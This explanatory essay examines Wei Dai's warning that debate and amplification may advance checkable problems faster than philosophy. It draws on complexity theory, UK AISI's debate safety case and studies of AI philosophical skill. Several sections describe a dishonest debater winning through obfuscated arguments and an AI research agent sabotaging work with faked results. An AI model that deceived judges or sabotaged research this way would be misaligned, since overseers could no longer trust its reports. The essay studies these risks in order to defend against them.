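# Will AI alignment methods speed up checkable problems and leave philosophy behind?

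## What did Wei Dai warn about in 2018?

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system try to do what its developers or users want. In December 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai described a problem that could arise even if this effort succeeds. The methods researchers use to align AI may speed up some kinds of intellectual work far more than others, and they may help philosophy least, though Dai thinks a good future partly depends on it.

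Dai is known for work in cryptography, including the b-money payment scheme, and has long written about AI safety, decision theory and the nature of philosophy. He gave his warning in "Three AI Safety Related Ideas", a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, dated 13 December on the mirror site GreaterWrong (2018). He condensed three posts into one because a health problem made typing hard. He first argued that AI designers should not assume that humans themselves are safe, and that designing AI brings both a duty and an opportunity to deal with human failings. He then proposed an AI that ultimately answers to idealized humans, such as simulated people in a safe environment, and learns from actual humans only as a guide to what the idealized ones would want.

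### The warning

The third idea takes up three sentences and a parenthesis. Several approaches to alignment, Dai wrote, will favour intellectual progress of the kind that resembles solving problems low in the polynomial hierarchy, which is a ranking of problems by how hard their answers are to check. He thought this would be bad under any of three conditions:

- Philosophical progress, his example of the "good" kind, sits disproportionately high in the hierarchy.
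- It lies outside the hierarchy entirely.
- People do not know how to formulate it as a set of problems low in the hierarchy.

He closed by asking for one thing, that more AI safety researchers keep the issue in view.

Dai was drawing an analogy, not claiming that ethics has a place in complexity theory. The condition about formulation also makes the warning harder to dismiss than it first looks. Even if somebody showed that philosophical questions have easily checked answers in principle, the worry would remain for as long as nobody could put the questions into a form that an AI system can work on.

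In the parenthesis, Dai specified that he was comparing a world with aligned AI to one with no AI. An aligned AI could push progress in a bad direction by that comparison and still push it in a good direction compared with a world that has only unaligned AI. So the warning is compatible with thinking that alignment research is well worth doing, and it gives nobody a reason to prefer an unaligned system.

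Dai did not say which approaches he had in mind, but debate and amplification both fit well. Researchers at OpenAI had proposed debate earlier that year, using terms from complexity theory. Amplification, a closely related method, came up repeatedly in the comments on his post.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who is a human or a model of one. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning system. For example, a judge who would never have found a fatal error in a long engineering report alone may recognise it at once when a debater points to the line. Debate is meant to make telling the truth the winning strategy, because an opponent can expose a lie.

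In amplification, a human takes a question that is too hard to answer alone, splits it into parts, gives the parts to AI assistants and combines their answers. A new AI learns to produce the combined answer directly, then becomes the assistant in the next round, so the human can take on harder questions each time. Both methods depend on a person recognising a good argument or a good step in one, and people's ability to do this might differ between mathematics and philosophy.

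### Differential intellectual progress

When a commenter asked Dai to reword the passage, he replied that it probably made sense only to people who knew the concept of differential intellectual progress. That concept, which predates the worry about alignment methods, means speeding up some kinds of intellectual work relative to others.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that some people would probably evade a ban on any technology with large commercial potential, but that people have some power over how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He wanted vaccines and sensors to come before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanotechnology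 to be in place before many independent powers could attack with it.

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technology to intellectual work. They defined differential intellectual progress as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress", according to LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress*. For AI, this meant that work on the philosophical, scientific and technical problems of safety should outpace work on making AI more capable. According to EA Forum's *Differential progress*, Bostrom later broadened "technology" to include ideas, institutions and methods, so his concept and theirs roughly coincide.

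Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Salamon all gave advice about what to work on. Dai used the same terms to describe how an alignment method could, as a side effect, change the order in which developments arrive without anyone choosing that order.

Deciding which technologies belong on the good side is harder than it looks from the definitions. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) went through several disputed cases. He pointed out that many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield would make an American first strike more likely, even though such a shield seems purely defensive. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, because it could reduce other risks, and Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now.

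### The nuclear weapons example

The commenter was not satisfied with the reference to the concept, and asked why people who dislike the direction of progress couldn't tell an aligned AI to do something else. The commenter reasoned that an aligned AI would be corrigible, meaning willing to let the people in charge correct it, redirect it or shut it down.

Dai answered with a toy example. In a world that has not invented nuclear weapons, someone builds an aligned AI that is extremely good at developing them and only a little better than humans at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody develop the weapons. But if more than one nation has access to the AI, and "aligned" means aligned to the user, the AI speeds up nuclear weapons development relative to every other kind of intellectual progress, and the expected value of the future goes down.

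Alignment never fails in this story, since each AI does what its user asks. The trouble comes from rivals using AIs whose skills are uneven. A government that would prefer no such weapons existed still has a reason to ask for them, because another government with the same AI may ask first. Without the rivalry, the commenter's answer would work, because a single user or a world government could leave the dangerous skill unused.

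The commenter then asked whether it would help to choose an alignment method that favours better kinds of progress, since an AI that is corrigible to its user might soon acquire whatever skills the method had left out, in order to serve that user better. Dai agreed that this "seems like an issue" and gave two possible solutions. The first, which the commenter had asked about, was that the AI might have a blind spot about retrofitting the missing skills. The second was an aligned AI that is especially good at coordinating with other AIs, so that they could agree not to develop nuclear weapons before anyone builds the AI that excels at developing them. He immediately doubted the second solution, because corrigibility might let any user override the agreement. If all else failed, he wrote, the only way to avoid a bad shift caused by AI might be to stop developing AI.

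The commenter's objection can also be a reason for hope. If a corrigible AI picks up whatever its users want, users who want good philosophy should get it too. But that would work only if some person or machine knows how to train for good philosophy, and Dai's condition about formulation covers the case where nobody does.

The nuclear weapons example also differs from the case it stands for, because nuclear weapons are harmful in themselves and most mathematics and engineering is not. Rapid progress in those fields makes the world worse off only if people gain new powers faster than they learn what to do with them, and if their mistakes cause serious harm.

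### Why philosophical mistakes could be costly

One commenter under the 2018 post thought that Dai had the danger backwards. People who follow a grand theory of society may conclude that they should kill a whole class to bring about a golden age, and their gut feelings stop them. Dai replied that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience and cannot be trusted outside it. He gave the example of a game on a very powerful computer that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. He asked whether the player may shut the game down, whether it helps to save the state first if the player never plans to resume it, and whether it matters if identical creatures live on in other copies. Dai added that never shutting the game down is not a safe default, because if shutting it down is permissible, the player may be wasting resources that could create more value elsewhere. He granted that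 reflection often goes wrong, but saw no alternative to getting better at it.

Two months later he set out the general case. Achieving a good long-term future, wrote Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, appears to require right answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard. At first he could think of three ways for AI to go right in this respect, and other people later suggested two more:

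1. People solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning good, and program that in. Dai's standard for success is an understanding of philosophical reasoning as good as the one we have of mathematical reasoning.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulated humans to do it.
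4. Humanity agrees to halt technological progress after AI but before colonising space, and spends thousands or millions of years on philosophy. Writers on the subject call this the long reflection.
5. AIs are corrigible to their users, and enough users care about philosophy for the AIs to protect them and their share of resources until they have worked the questions out, with no disaster from ignorance in the meantime.

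Dai thought competitive pressure, the difficulty of coordination and human unreliability made it hard to reach any of these without something going wrong.

Shmi, a commenter with a background in physics, suspected that Dai was arguing from lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had listed the ways he and others could think of, and that repeated failure to find an easy one is at least some evidence of difficulty. Shmi accepted this but replied that quantum electrodynamics became the most precise theory in physics even though, by Shmi's account, it is still mathematically inconsistent. On this view, alignment might likewise get far enough without settled foundations.

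The reply that most limits the argument came from a commenter called William_S, who suggested that a fairly good future might need only a modest amount of philosophy, while an optimal one might need a great deal. Dai conceded "a significant chance that we could just get lucky", and said only that anyone trying to minimise existential risk should not count on it. William_S eventually accepted a weaker version of the argument, in which philosophy deserves more effort because a lot of value is at stake, but there is still hope for a decent future without that effort. That seems to be what the argument establishes. Dai also argued that AI systems might corrupt people's values, on purpose or by accident, with persuasive but unsound arguments. This could spoil even a modestly good future, and he saw few defences against it other than better philosophy.

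### Would AI widen the gap?

High stakes alone do not show that AI makes matters worse, but Dai had argued that it would before the 2018 post, in an exchange with Paul Christiano, who devised amplification. Dai wrote that the activities that had gained most or earliest from AI were those that people understand best in computational terms, such as scientific computation, mathematical proof and chess. He expected moral philosophy to be among the last to benefit, because people can hardly say what they are doing when they try to work out their values, or how they would recognise a correct answer.

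Christiano granted that AI might affect technology and philosophy differently but thought that Dai overestimated the difference. He also tentatively estimated that the total loss from philosophical errors over the next "subjective century" would be modest. He was more confident that researchers should treat metaphilosophy and the control of AI as separate problems, so that worries about one need not discourage work on the other. Dai replied that he did not want to discourage him.

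In the comments on the 2019 post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noted that technology already moves faster than philosophy, so the question is whether AI will make the gap grow faster than it otherwise would. He doubted that it would. He expected AI systems to develop roughly the human mix of abilities, and thought philosophy might even gain, because so much philosophical writing is available for training and because humans are only just capable of philosophy, which leaves room for improvement.

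Dai answered that science has far more papers than philosophy and, more importantly, has experiments. An AI's engineering mistakes eventually show up in the real world, and philosophy has no comparable check, so developers can push AI much harder on technology without its going "off the rails". He also expected developers to invest where there is market demand. Shah accepted the point about experiments for AI that works on these subjects directly. For AI that works through human reasoning, as amplification does, he saw a reason to be pessimistic about solving metaphilosophy, but no clear reason why technology would gain relative to it. This is a problem for the 2018 warning, which was about alignment methods in particular, because Dai's best argument here applies to machine learning in general. It applies least clearly to amplification, one of the methods that seem to fit his description.

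Shah remained optimistic, but he removed that view from his planned newsletter entry because he had no good arguments for it. Dai has kept returning to the subject, including in a later Forethought interview with Fin Moorhouse, *Could AI help solve philosophy*. They discussed whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

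### Where the remedy came from

The request to build philosophically able AI came from Shah's summary of the post for his Alignment Newsletter, not from Dai's 2018 passage. Because the original was so short, Shah first pasted a draft of the summary into the comments to check that he had not changed the meaning.

Shah's version leaves out the polynomial hierarchy and instead describes a hedonic paradise in which everyone constantly takes recreational drugs without side effects and would be unlikely to ever check whether this was what they wanted. He wrote that AI should help people work out what they care about before they make drastic and irreversible changes, and that this suggests a need for systems that "differentially advance our philosophical capabilities" relative to others, such as technological ones. Dai asked for changes to the parts about designers' obligations and idealized humans,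 but not to this sentence.

Dai had pointed to a possible defect in alignment methods, which researchers might address by changing the methods, by slowing other kinds of progress or, at the extreme, by not building AI. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter turned this warning into a goal for AI development, which is a reasonable inference but leaves out Dai's suggestion that alignment methods might be part of the cause. In his own opinion, printed below the summary, Shah wrote that the problems were real and neglected, but that safe AI would probably have to rely on humans making philosophical progress themselves. People have worked on philosophy for thousands of years, and he was pessimistic that an AI system could do better than all that effort, and get it right on the first try, without human feedback.

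## Why would debate and amplification favour problems that are easy to check?

Dai's warning uses terms from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they need. The most basic class, P, contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding that proof takes far longer. For example, anyone can quickly check a completed sudoku grid, but completing a very large one can be extremely hard.

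In an NP problem, the answer is yes exactly when there is an x that passes a test R(x), where R runs in polynomial time. The next level up adds a "for all", so the answer is yes exactly when there is an x such that, for all y, R(x, y) holds. At level k, the test is preceded by k phrases that alternate between "there is" and "for all". Together, these levels make up the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of alternations can grow with the length of the question, the result is PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

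Most complexity theorists think these classes all differ, but nobody has proved it. Even P and PSPACE might be the same class, in which case all the classes would equal P.

### What a judge gains from a debate

Suppose a chemical plant has 20 switches and 20 valves, and any combination of valves may jam. Is there a setting of the switches that keeps the plant safe however the valves jam? Each setting x is a string of 20 bits, and so is each pattern of jams y. There are 1,048,576 settings and the same number of patterns, which makes about 1.1 trillion pairs. A brute-force search might have to run the safety test R on every pair.

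In a two-move debate, one AI, Alice, names a setting. Another, Bob, answers with the pattern of jams that seems most likely to defeat it, and the judge runs R once on that setting and pattern. Bob has no winning reply if Alice names a safe setting, but can defeat anything Alice names if no safe setting exists. The debaters now do the search, so the judge can rely on that single check only if both of them play well.

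In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) extended this to any number of moves. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and showed that, for every problem in PSPACE, some such judge gets the right answer if the debaters play optimally over polynomially many moves. A judge who checks a single AI's answer can solve only problems in NP. The PSPACE proof is short because a textbook theorem turns any PSPACE problem into a chain of alternating quantifiers, which correspond to the two debaters' alternating turns.

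| Class | Form of the question q | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| P | R(q) | The judge answers alone |
| NP | There is an x: R(q, x) | One AI answers and the judge checks |
| Level 2 | There is an x, for all y: R(q, x, y) | One AI answers and another objects |
| Level k | k alternating phrases, then R | A debate of k moves |
| PSPACE | Alternations grow with the length of q | A debate whose length grows with the question |

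One example is a debate between Alice and Bob over how many primes there are below some large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on, until they disagree about a single number. For numbers up to about a million, this takes 20 halvings. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime.

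Amplification reaches the same class by splitting questions into smaller ones. To count the primes in a range, a human asks AI assistants to count those in each half and adds the answers, while the assistants split their own halves in the same way. With polynomially many layers of splitting, the tree of subquestions can have exponentially many branches, but a computer can work through it one branch at a time in polynomial memory. Irving and colleagues therefore expected the two methods to have similar power in theory, but called the equivalence far from exact, partly because a judge gives feedback on a whole debate, whereas amplification gets feedback at every step.

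### Does the theorem refute Dai?

PSPACE contains every level of the polynomial hierarchy, so the theorem doesn't confine debate to problems near the bottom of that hierarchy. Researchers have since shown that unlimited debaters can reach NEXP, a class at least as large as PSPACE, through cross-examination, a variant of debate that punishes debaters for contradicting themselves. Irving has argued that because humans are unreliable, a method that reaches a higher class should, other things equal, give them more help in noticing problems with AI systems.

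But Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as "analogies only", and real debates fall well short of the ideal. A debate with a fixed number of moves reaches only the corresponding level of the hierarchy, and people can follow only so many moves. The 2018 paper considers a judge who faces 100 statements but can keep only three in mind at a time. This judge is still powerful in theory, but the researchers thought a human in that position might make more mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by the alignment team of the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that most earlier experiments used simple protocols that broke arguments down through only a few layers. So the debates that people have run sit low in the hierarchy, as Dai's wording implies.

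Real debaters have limits too, but in the original scheme an honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater can win with only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many. This makes debate more practical, but the guarantee now covers only work that an efficient honest system could do, not the whole of PSPACE.

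Many engineering problems are also too large for a short debate, so neither limit is specific to philosophy. Dai's argument depends most on the assumption that the judge has a test R to apply at the end.

### When the judge has no test

The experiment in the 2018 paper used a problem with checkable answers. Two AI players saw a handwritten digit, and one had to argue for a wrong label. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a program trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from a debate. The players could not lie about a pixel, and the researchers knew the true digit. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could accept results on pictures and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions.

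A debate about an everyday question can also come down to a fact the judge can check, even if nobody has formalised what makes a good answer. In another of their examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks, which the judge can look up.

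Under his 2018 post, Dai asked whether a player may shut down a game that has accidentally evolved seemingly sentient creatures. Alice could argue that shutting it down is permissible because identical creatures live on in other copies. Bob could reply that this does nothing for the creatures in this copy, and Alice could answer that if the copies are identical, there is no further fact about which creature is which. The moves alternate as the theorem requires, but the judge has no R to run when they stop. The judge can rely only on intuitions about people and animals, who can't be paused, saved or duplicated.

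The trouble here is that nobody has specified R, not that the question sits too high in the hierarchy. Without R, the question has no place in the hierarchy and the theorem does not apply. So the objection from PSPACE does not answer Dai's concern that people may not know how to turn philosophy into problems low in the hierarchy. His other concern, that philosophy might simply sit high in the hierarchy, would be much weaker if long debates became practical.

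Amplification needs somebody who knows how to split the question into parts. Counting primes splits into smaller counts, and a bridge design splits into loads and materials that engineers can test. The question about the game splits into whether the creatures are sentient, whether saving the state preserves what matters, and whether copies count separately, but each part is about as hard as the whole. This partly answers Rohin Shah, who saw no clear reason why amplification would help technology more than philosophy. Technology and philosophy both rely on human reasoning, but technical questions more often split into parts that somebody can check.

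Irving and colleagues warned that their result might fail if AI systems need powerful but informal reasoning, or if humans cannot formalise their criteria for judgment. As a partial safeguard, they proposed that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that the ignorance is justified. They also suggested asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If each new statement still reverses the judge's opinion at the end, debate is not working on that question.

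### Philosophy as a debate without end

Dai took up that possibility in February 2019 in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, a post inspired largely by the 2018 debate paper. He described philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering, and suggested that it may be a fully general but painfully slow way of solving problems. If it can handle any problem in a very large class, its complexity must be at least that of the hardest problem in the class.

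Dai contrasted philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can settle any debate. That makes mathematics resemble NP, though in practice people may need a couple of extra rounds to find and fix flaws in the proof. In philosophy, people keep proposing arguments, counterarguments and replies, and Dai thought there might be no fixed number of rounds that is enough to settle every problem.

He also compared philosophy to a type of computer that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber described. It can change its answer after printing it, and it counts as having solved a problem if it makes only finitely many changes and its last answer is right, even if it never stops running. For example, such a machine can work out whether any given program will ever finish. It prints "no", runs the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program finishes. Its last answer is always correct, but someone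 who sees "no" can never be sure that it won't change.

No ordinary computer can solve that problem for all programs, so a field that worked like Schmidhuber's machine could lie outside the polynomial hierarchy. Dai offered this only as a resemblance, and philosophers may never stop changing their minds. Training by debate needs a verdict at some point, but if philosophy works this way, nobody can tell at that point whether an important revision is still to come. Dai added that if people do not understand how the machine works inside, they have no good way of knowing whether an AI trained on its visible behaviour will converge to the same answers.

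One commenter under the post rejected the whole description, arguing that philosophers are good at asking questions but bad at answering them, and that their job is to separate a manageable piece from a big question for some science to work on. If so, AI that excels at checkable problems would help greatly with each piece once someone has separated it. But separating out the pieces would still be philosophy, and Dai said people may not know how to do that.

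### Flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can sometimes win even where a test exists, by making an obfuscated argument, in which the error is too hard to locate. Suppose Alice asserts that a 1,000-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two enormous primes. Bob can use a fast test to show that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice sorts the possible divisors into a thousand ranges and asserts of each range that it contains no divisor. At least one of these assertions is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which. Under the original rules, Bob has to attack a particular assertion, so he probably chooses a true one and loses. The judge could settle this case with the same fast test, but for other obfuscated arguments no such test exists.

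Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their protocol, one AI, the prover, breaks its argument into subclaims. A second AI, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability, so it does not have to identify the false one. The rewards are meant to stop obfuscated arguments from winning.

The protocol assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. A conclusion that requires 1,000 independent subclaims to be true can violate this assumption. Its probability is about 90% if each subclaim has a probability of 99.99%, but about 37% if each has a probability of 99.9%. An estimator that cannot tell 99.99% from 99.9% cannot judge such an argument. Irving has explained that the two debaters must also have access to the same heuristics, because a much stronger prover could make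 arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.

The protocol returns no answer to unstable questions, which UK AISI describes as safe but not useful. This could produce the imbalance that Dai feared. If philosophical arguments tend to be unstable, a well-designed system would decline to answer philosophical questions while still answering technical ones. Nobody knows yet whether philosophical arguments do tend to be unstable, and UK AISI lists whether stability is a real problem in practice as an open question.

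### The 2025 safety case sketch

UK AISI's document is the most detailed attempt so far to show how debate could make a powerful AI system safe. It sets out a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system will not cause unacceptable harm in a particular setting. The system here is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, and the main danger covered is sabotage, such as faked results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, does one or two weeks of human work, and then returns something like a research paper.

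The team limited the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excluded any that involve value judgements. They expected humans to have less systematic bias in this domain. This is sensible for a first safety case, but it means the most developed plan for debate leaves out much of the philosophy Dai cares about.

Even within those limits, the case assumes that the judges, or models that imitate them, reliably reward correct answers. Random mistakes should average out during training, but systematic ones would not. In principle, a vast computation could expand every possible argument and counterargument and have a human judge each branch. Debate is a way of getting the same answer with much less computation. If humans share a bias, that answer can be wrong before debate begins.

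UK AISI expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. In mathematics, researchers can compare judges' verdicts with the correct answers. In fields without known answers, they can only look for obvious mistakes and familiar biases, and may miss biases nobody has noticed. Testing whether debate works is therefore much easier in mathematics than in ethics, which gives developers a reason to trust and use it in mathematics first.

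### Dai's exchange with Irving

Dai raised this assumption in the comments on the sketch. He worried that the debaters or the questions would push judges into situations unlike any they had faced. He wrote that humans seem to cope with unfamiliar situations through philosophical reasoning, which is slow and may be hard for AI to learn.

Irving, one of the researchers behind the sketch, broadly agreed. His team was looking for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from the questions humans usually get right. He conceded that the protocol would not be competitive if people need AI advice on unfamiliar questions and the debaters cannot build up to them from familiar ones. He also suggested formalising parts of a subject so that the method relies less on human judgement.

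Dai did not think formalising would work for philosophy. He pointed to decision theory and to Solomonoff induction, a mathematical account of ideal prediction, where formal proposals had looked good at first but turned out to be flawed. Irving replied that both had held up as Newtonian physics has, because they are useful across a wide range of cases, though wrong at the extremes. Dai answered that nobody can say exactly where the philosophical theories hold. He wrote that an AI that answered every physics question with Newton's laws would be disastrous, especially if it had adversaries.

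Irving replied that people often discover the limits of a theory long before they find its replacement, as physicists did with Newton's. A debate could then establish that a question lies beyond those limits, and the system could decline to answer. People could not then use some of their AI's knowledge, which is tolerable unless they need it to survive competition. Irving put a lower probability than Dai did on these problems causing serious trouble, "but not that low".

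Irving has the stronger argument about safety, because a system that stays silent when it can't answer reliably is much less dangerous than one that bluffs. But his fallback concedes much of the point Dai made in 2018. Irving hoped that if the hard philosophy remained unsolved, people would recognise this and get value from AI on other questions. AI would then speed up work on those questions but not on the hard philosophy.

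Another commenter, an AI safety researcher who also works on decision theory, thought that Dai was conflating two kinds of difficulty. The first arises when a question has a true answer that takes a lot of computation to find. Such questions cause trouble for debate, but they will also come up in technical subjects, probably sooner, so researchers need a general solution and have no reason to focus on philosophy. The second, which the commenter saw in ethics and decision theory, arises when a question has no true answer and people can only weigh their intuitions and decide what they want. The commenter shared Dai's concern that people could waste most of the future's value by deliberating badly, but saw this as separate from the technical task of making debate work.

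The distinction is useful, though philosophers disagree about whether ethics has true answers. It does not answer the 2018 warning, because Dai never claimed that philosophy would make debate fail at its technical task. Debate could work perfectly on every question with a true answer and still not help with the rest. It might even do harm there, since the training rewards a winner even when no true answer exists. Unless judges learn to reward debaters for pointing out that a question has no true answer, the AI would learn to give whichever answer best suits the judges' existing intuitions.

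## Is AI getting better at philosophy more slowly than at mathematics?

By late 2026, AI systems had helped resolve longstanding conjectures in mathematics. If philosophy is falling behind, as Dai feared, the gap should be visible by now. There is good reason to expect a gap, but because of how developers make AI more capable rather than how they align it.

### Answers that a program can mark

Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to a high score. For competition problems the program checks the final number, for programming tasks it runs tests on the code, and for formal mathematics a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. Nobody has to read the attempts, so developers can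 repeat the process millions of times.

No program can score an argument about whether a simulated creature matters morally. Developers can pay people to grade such arguments, or train a model to imitate the graders, but this is slower and can reward arguments that merely sound good. OpenAI's 2024 results for o1, an early reasoning model, showed large gains in subjects such as calculus and chemistry but little improvement in writing.

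This gives some support to Dai's prediction but not to his explanation. His 2018 warning was about alignment methods such as debate and amplification, whereas verifiable rewards are part of capability training. Philosophy could fall behind mathematics even if nobody used those alignment methods.

### Dai's three-part model

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and changing a hidden mental state in response to what one reads, which affects how one later does the other two. For example, someone who reads a thought experiment about duplicating a person may stop trusting their intuitions about survival, and so read every later argument about identity differently. If they publish a reply, it will contain a new argument but no record of that change.

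Dai thought that machine learning might be able to learn to evaluate arguments. But he thought there was too little data to learn how philosophers come up with ideas, and nobody can observe the hidden state. Developers could search for the arguments that a trained evaluator rates highest, but this would leave out the other two parts, and he could not see how anyone could be confident that it wouldn't end in disaster.

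He wrote this in early 2019, before AI could write a passable philosophy essay, and his doubt about AI proposing ideas now looks too strong. A referee commenting under Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) wrote that AI-written papers often contain an interesting idea, but that about half of them seem to make the same claim, that AI can't be a knower or give testimony. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that AI can produce philosophical ideas, though with less variety than a community of philosophers would.

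### The case that philosophy will keep up

The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. He thinks its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than the other sciences' methods differ from each other, and that thousands of researchers advance it bit by bit. If he is right, an AI that becomes excellent at mathematics and physics should pick up much of what it needs for philosophy.

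Progress also depends on demand. Companies can sell better software more easily than better ethics, so philosophy could lag for lack of funding even if it needs no special skills. Demand might grow later if unanswered philosophical questions start to hold up scientific or technological work. But when AI is advancing very fast, even a slightly slower pace could soon leave philosophy far behind.

Dai replies that people understand mathematics and science much better than philosophy. Axiomatic set theory captures a good deal of what mathematicians do, and Solomonoff induction does something similar for scientific prediction. He has challenged people who call philosophy a science to propose an equivalent for philosophy.

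Even if Williamson is right about how philosophers work, AI could still learn philosophy more slowly than mathematics because, as Dai points out, mistakes in philosophy take longer to discover.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a reason to hope that AI can get better at philosophy without feedback on its philosophical answers. Evolution did not select for skill at philosophical puzzles, but it produced a general ability to reason that lets people make some progress on them. Training an AI to reason well about checkable problems might have the same side effect. He was unsure whether it would, because careful reasoning may only make an AI's beliefs consistent, so an AI that starts from bad intuitions might stay wrong.

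### What AI has done in mathematics

AI systems now contribute to mathematical research as well as solving set problems. By September 2026, they had helped to produce new proofs and answer open research questions, according to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). Some of this work resolved longstanding conjectures, and some substantially improved bounds, which are proven limits on a quantity whose exact value isn't yet known.

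Mathematicians can also confirm such results without relying on anyone's judgement of the argument. When an AI writes a proof in the language Lean, a computer checks every step.

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, better shows how fast AI is improving at mathematics. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025. Newer models have scored much higher.

### How well AI judges philosophical arguments

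Nobody has a comparable record for philosophy, but several groups have asked experts to grade AI's work or set a standard for it. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tested the evaluating part of Dai's model in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 critiques of short argumentative texts on topics including ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. Six people gave the critiques 1,458 ratings in total, though Emery Cooper rated almost every critique and the others rated far fewer. Models then rated the same critiques.

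One of the texts defends the view that people can derive an "ought" from an "is" with this argument: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because that premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim comes from the second premise, which implies that all her moral beliefs are true. Three human raters gave the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

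On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's by a weighted average of 0.139, while those of GPT-5, the best model, differed by 0.208. Two other raters came closer to Cooper than GPT-5 did. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the top models were beginning to approach experts. The models had also improved quickly. On a measure of how often a model puts two critiques in the wrong order, weighted by how much the order matters, random guessing scores 0.173. A GPT-4o version from August 2024 scored 0.146, and GPT-5, released a year later, scored 0.080.

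The test also gives some evidence on whether skill in mathematics carries over to conceptual questions. The researchers ran several models with and without extended "thinking", the long private reasoning that helps so much with mathematics, and found that it made little difference. With it, Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess was that developers train this thinking mainly on problems with easily checked answers, and that the training doesn't generalise to questions like these. The result counts against the optimistic reading of Williamson, but only modestly, because the two highest-ranked models, GPT-5 and o3-pro, were reasoning models.

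### How philosophers rate AI's own answers

AI's results look better when it has to write philosophy. Meng, Ye and colleagues (*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, 2025) followed a group of philosophy scholars and students, initially 16 people, for three years. Each year the participants proposed questions they thought would best separate human answers from AI ones. Eleven philosophers with doctorates each answered one question, and a language model answered them all. The participants then rated the mixed, anonymous answers out of 5.

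| Year | Model | AI average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025 the AI was ahead on all six criteria, including rigour (4.4 against 3.9) and originality (3.8 against 3.6). With only eleven human answers a year, a couple of careless ones could shift the average. Some of the raters were undergraduates.

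The same participants grew more sceptical in interviews. One described using a *reductio ad absurdum* against the AI's argument about free will, and said the AI just repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. This may be prejudice, since the participants knew in the interviews that they were talking about AI. But the complaint was about how the AI responds to sustained criticism, where Dai's hidden state should matter most, and the blind test covered only single answers.

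Bentham's Bulldog rates current models above most undergraduates but below doctoral students. A reader commenting on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) disputed the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's claim that human experts think "differently and better" than language models. These are individual impressions, which are weaker evidence than blind ratings.

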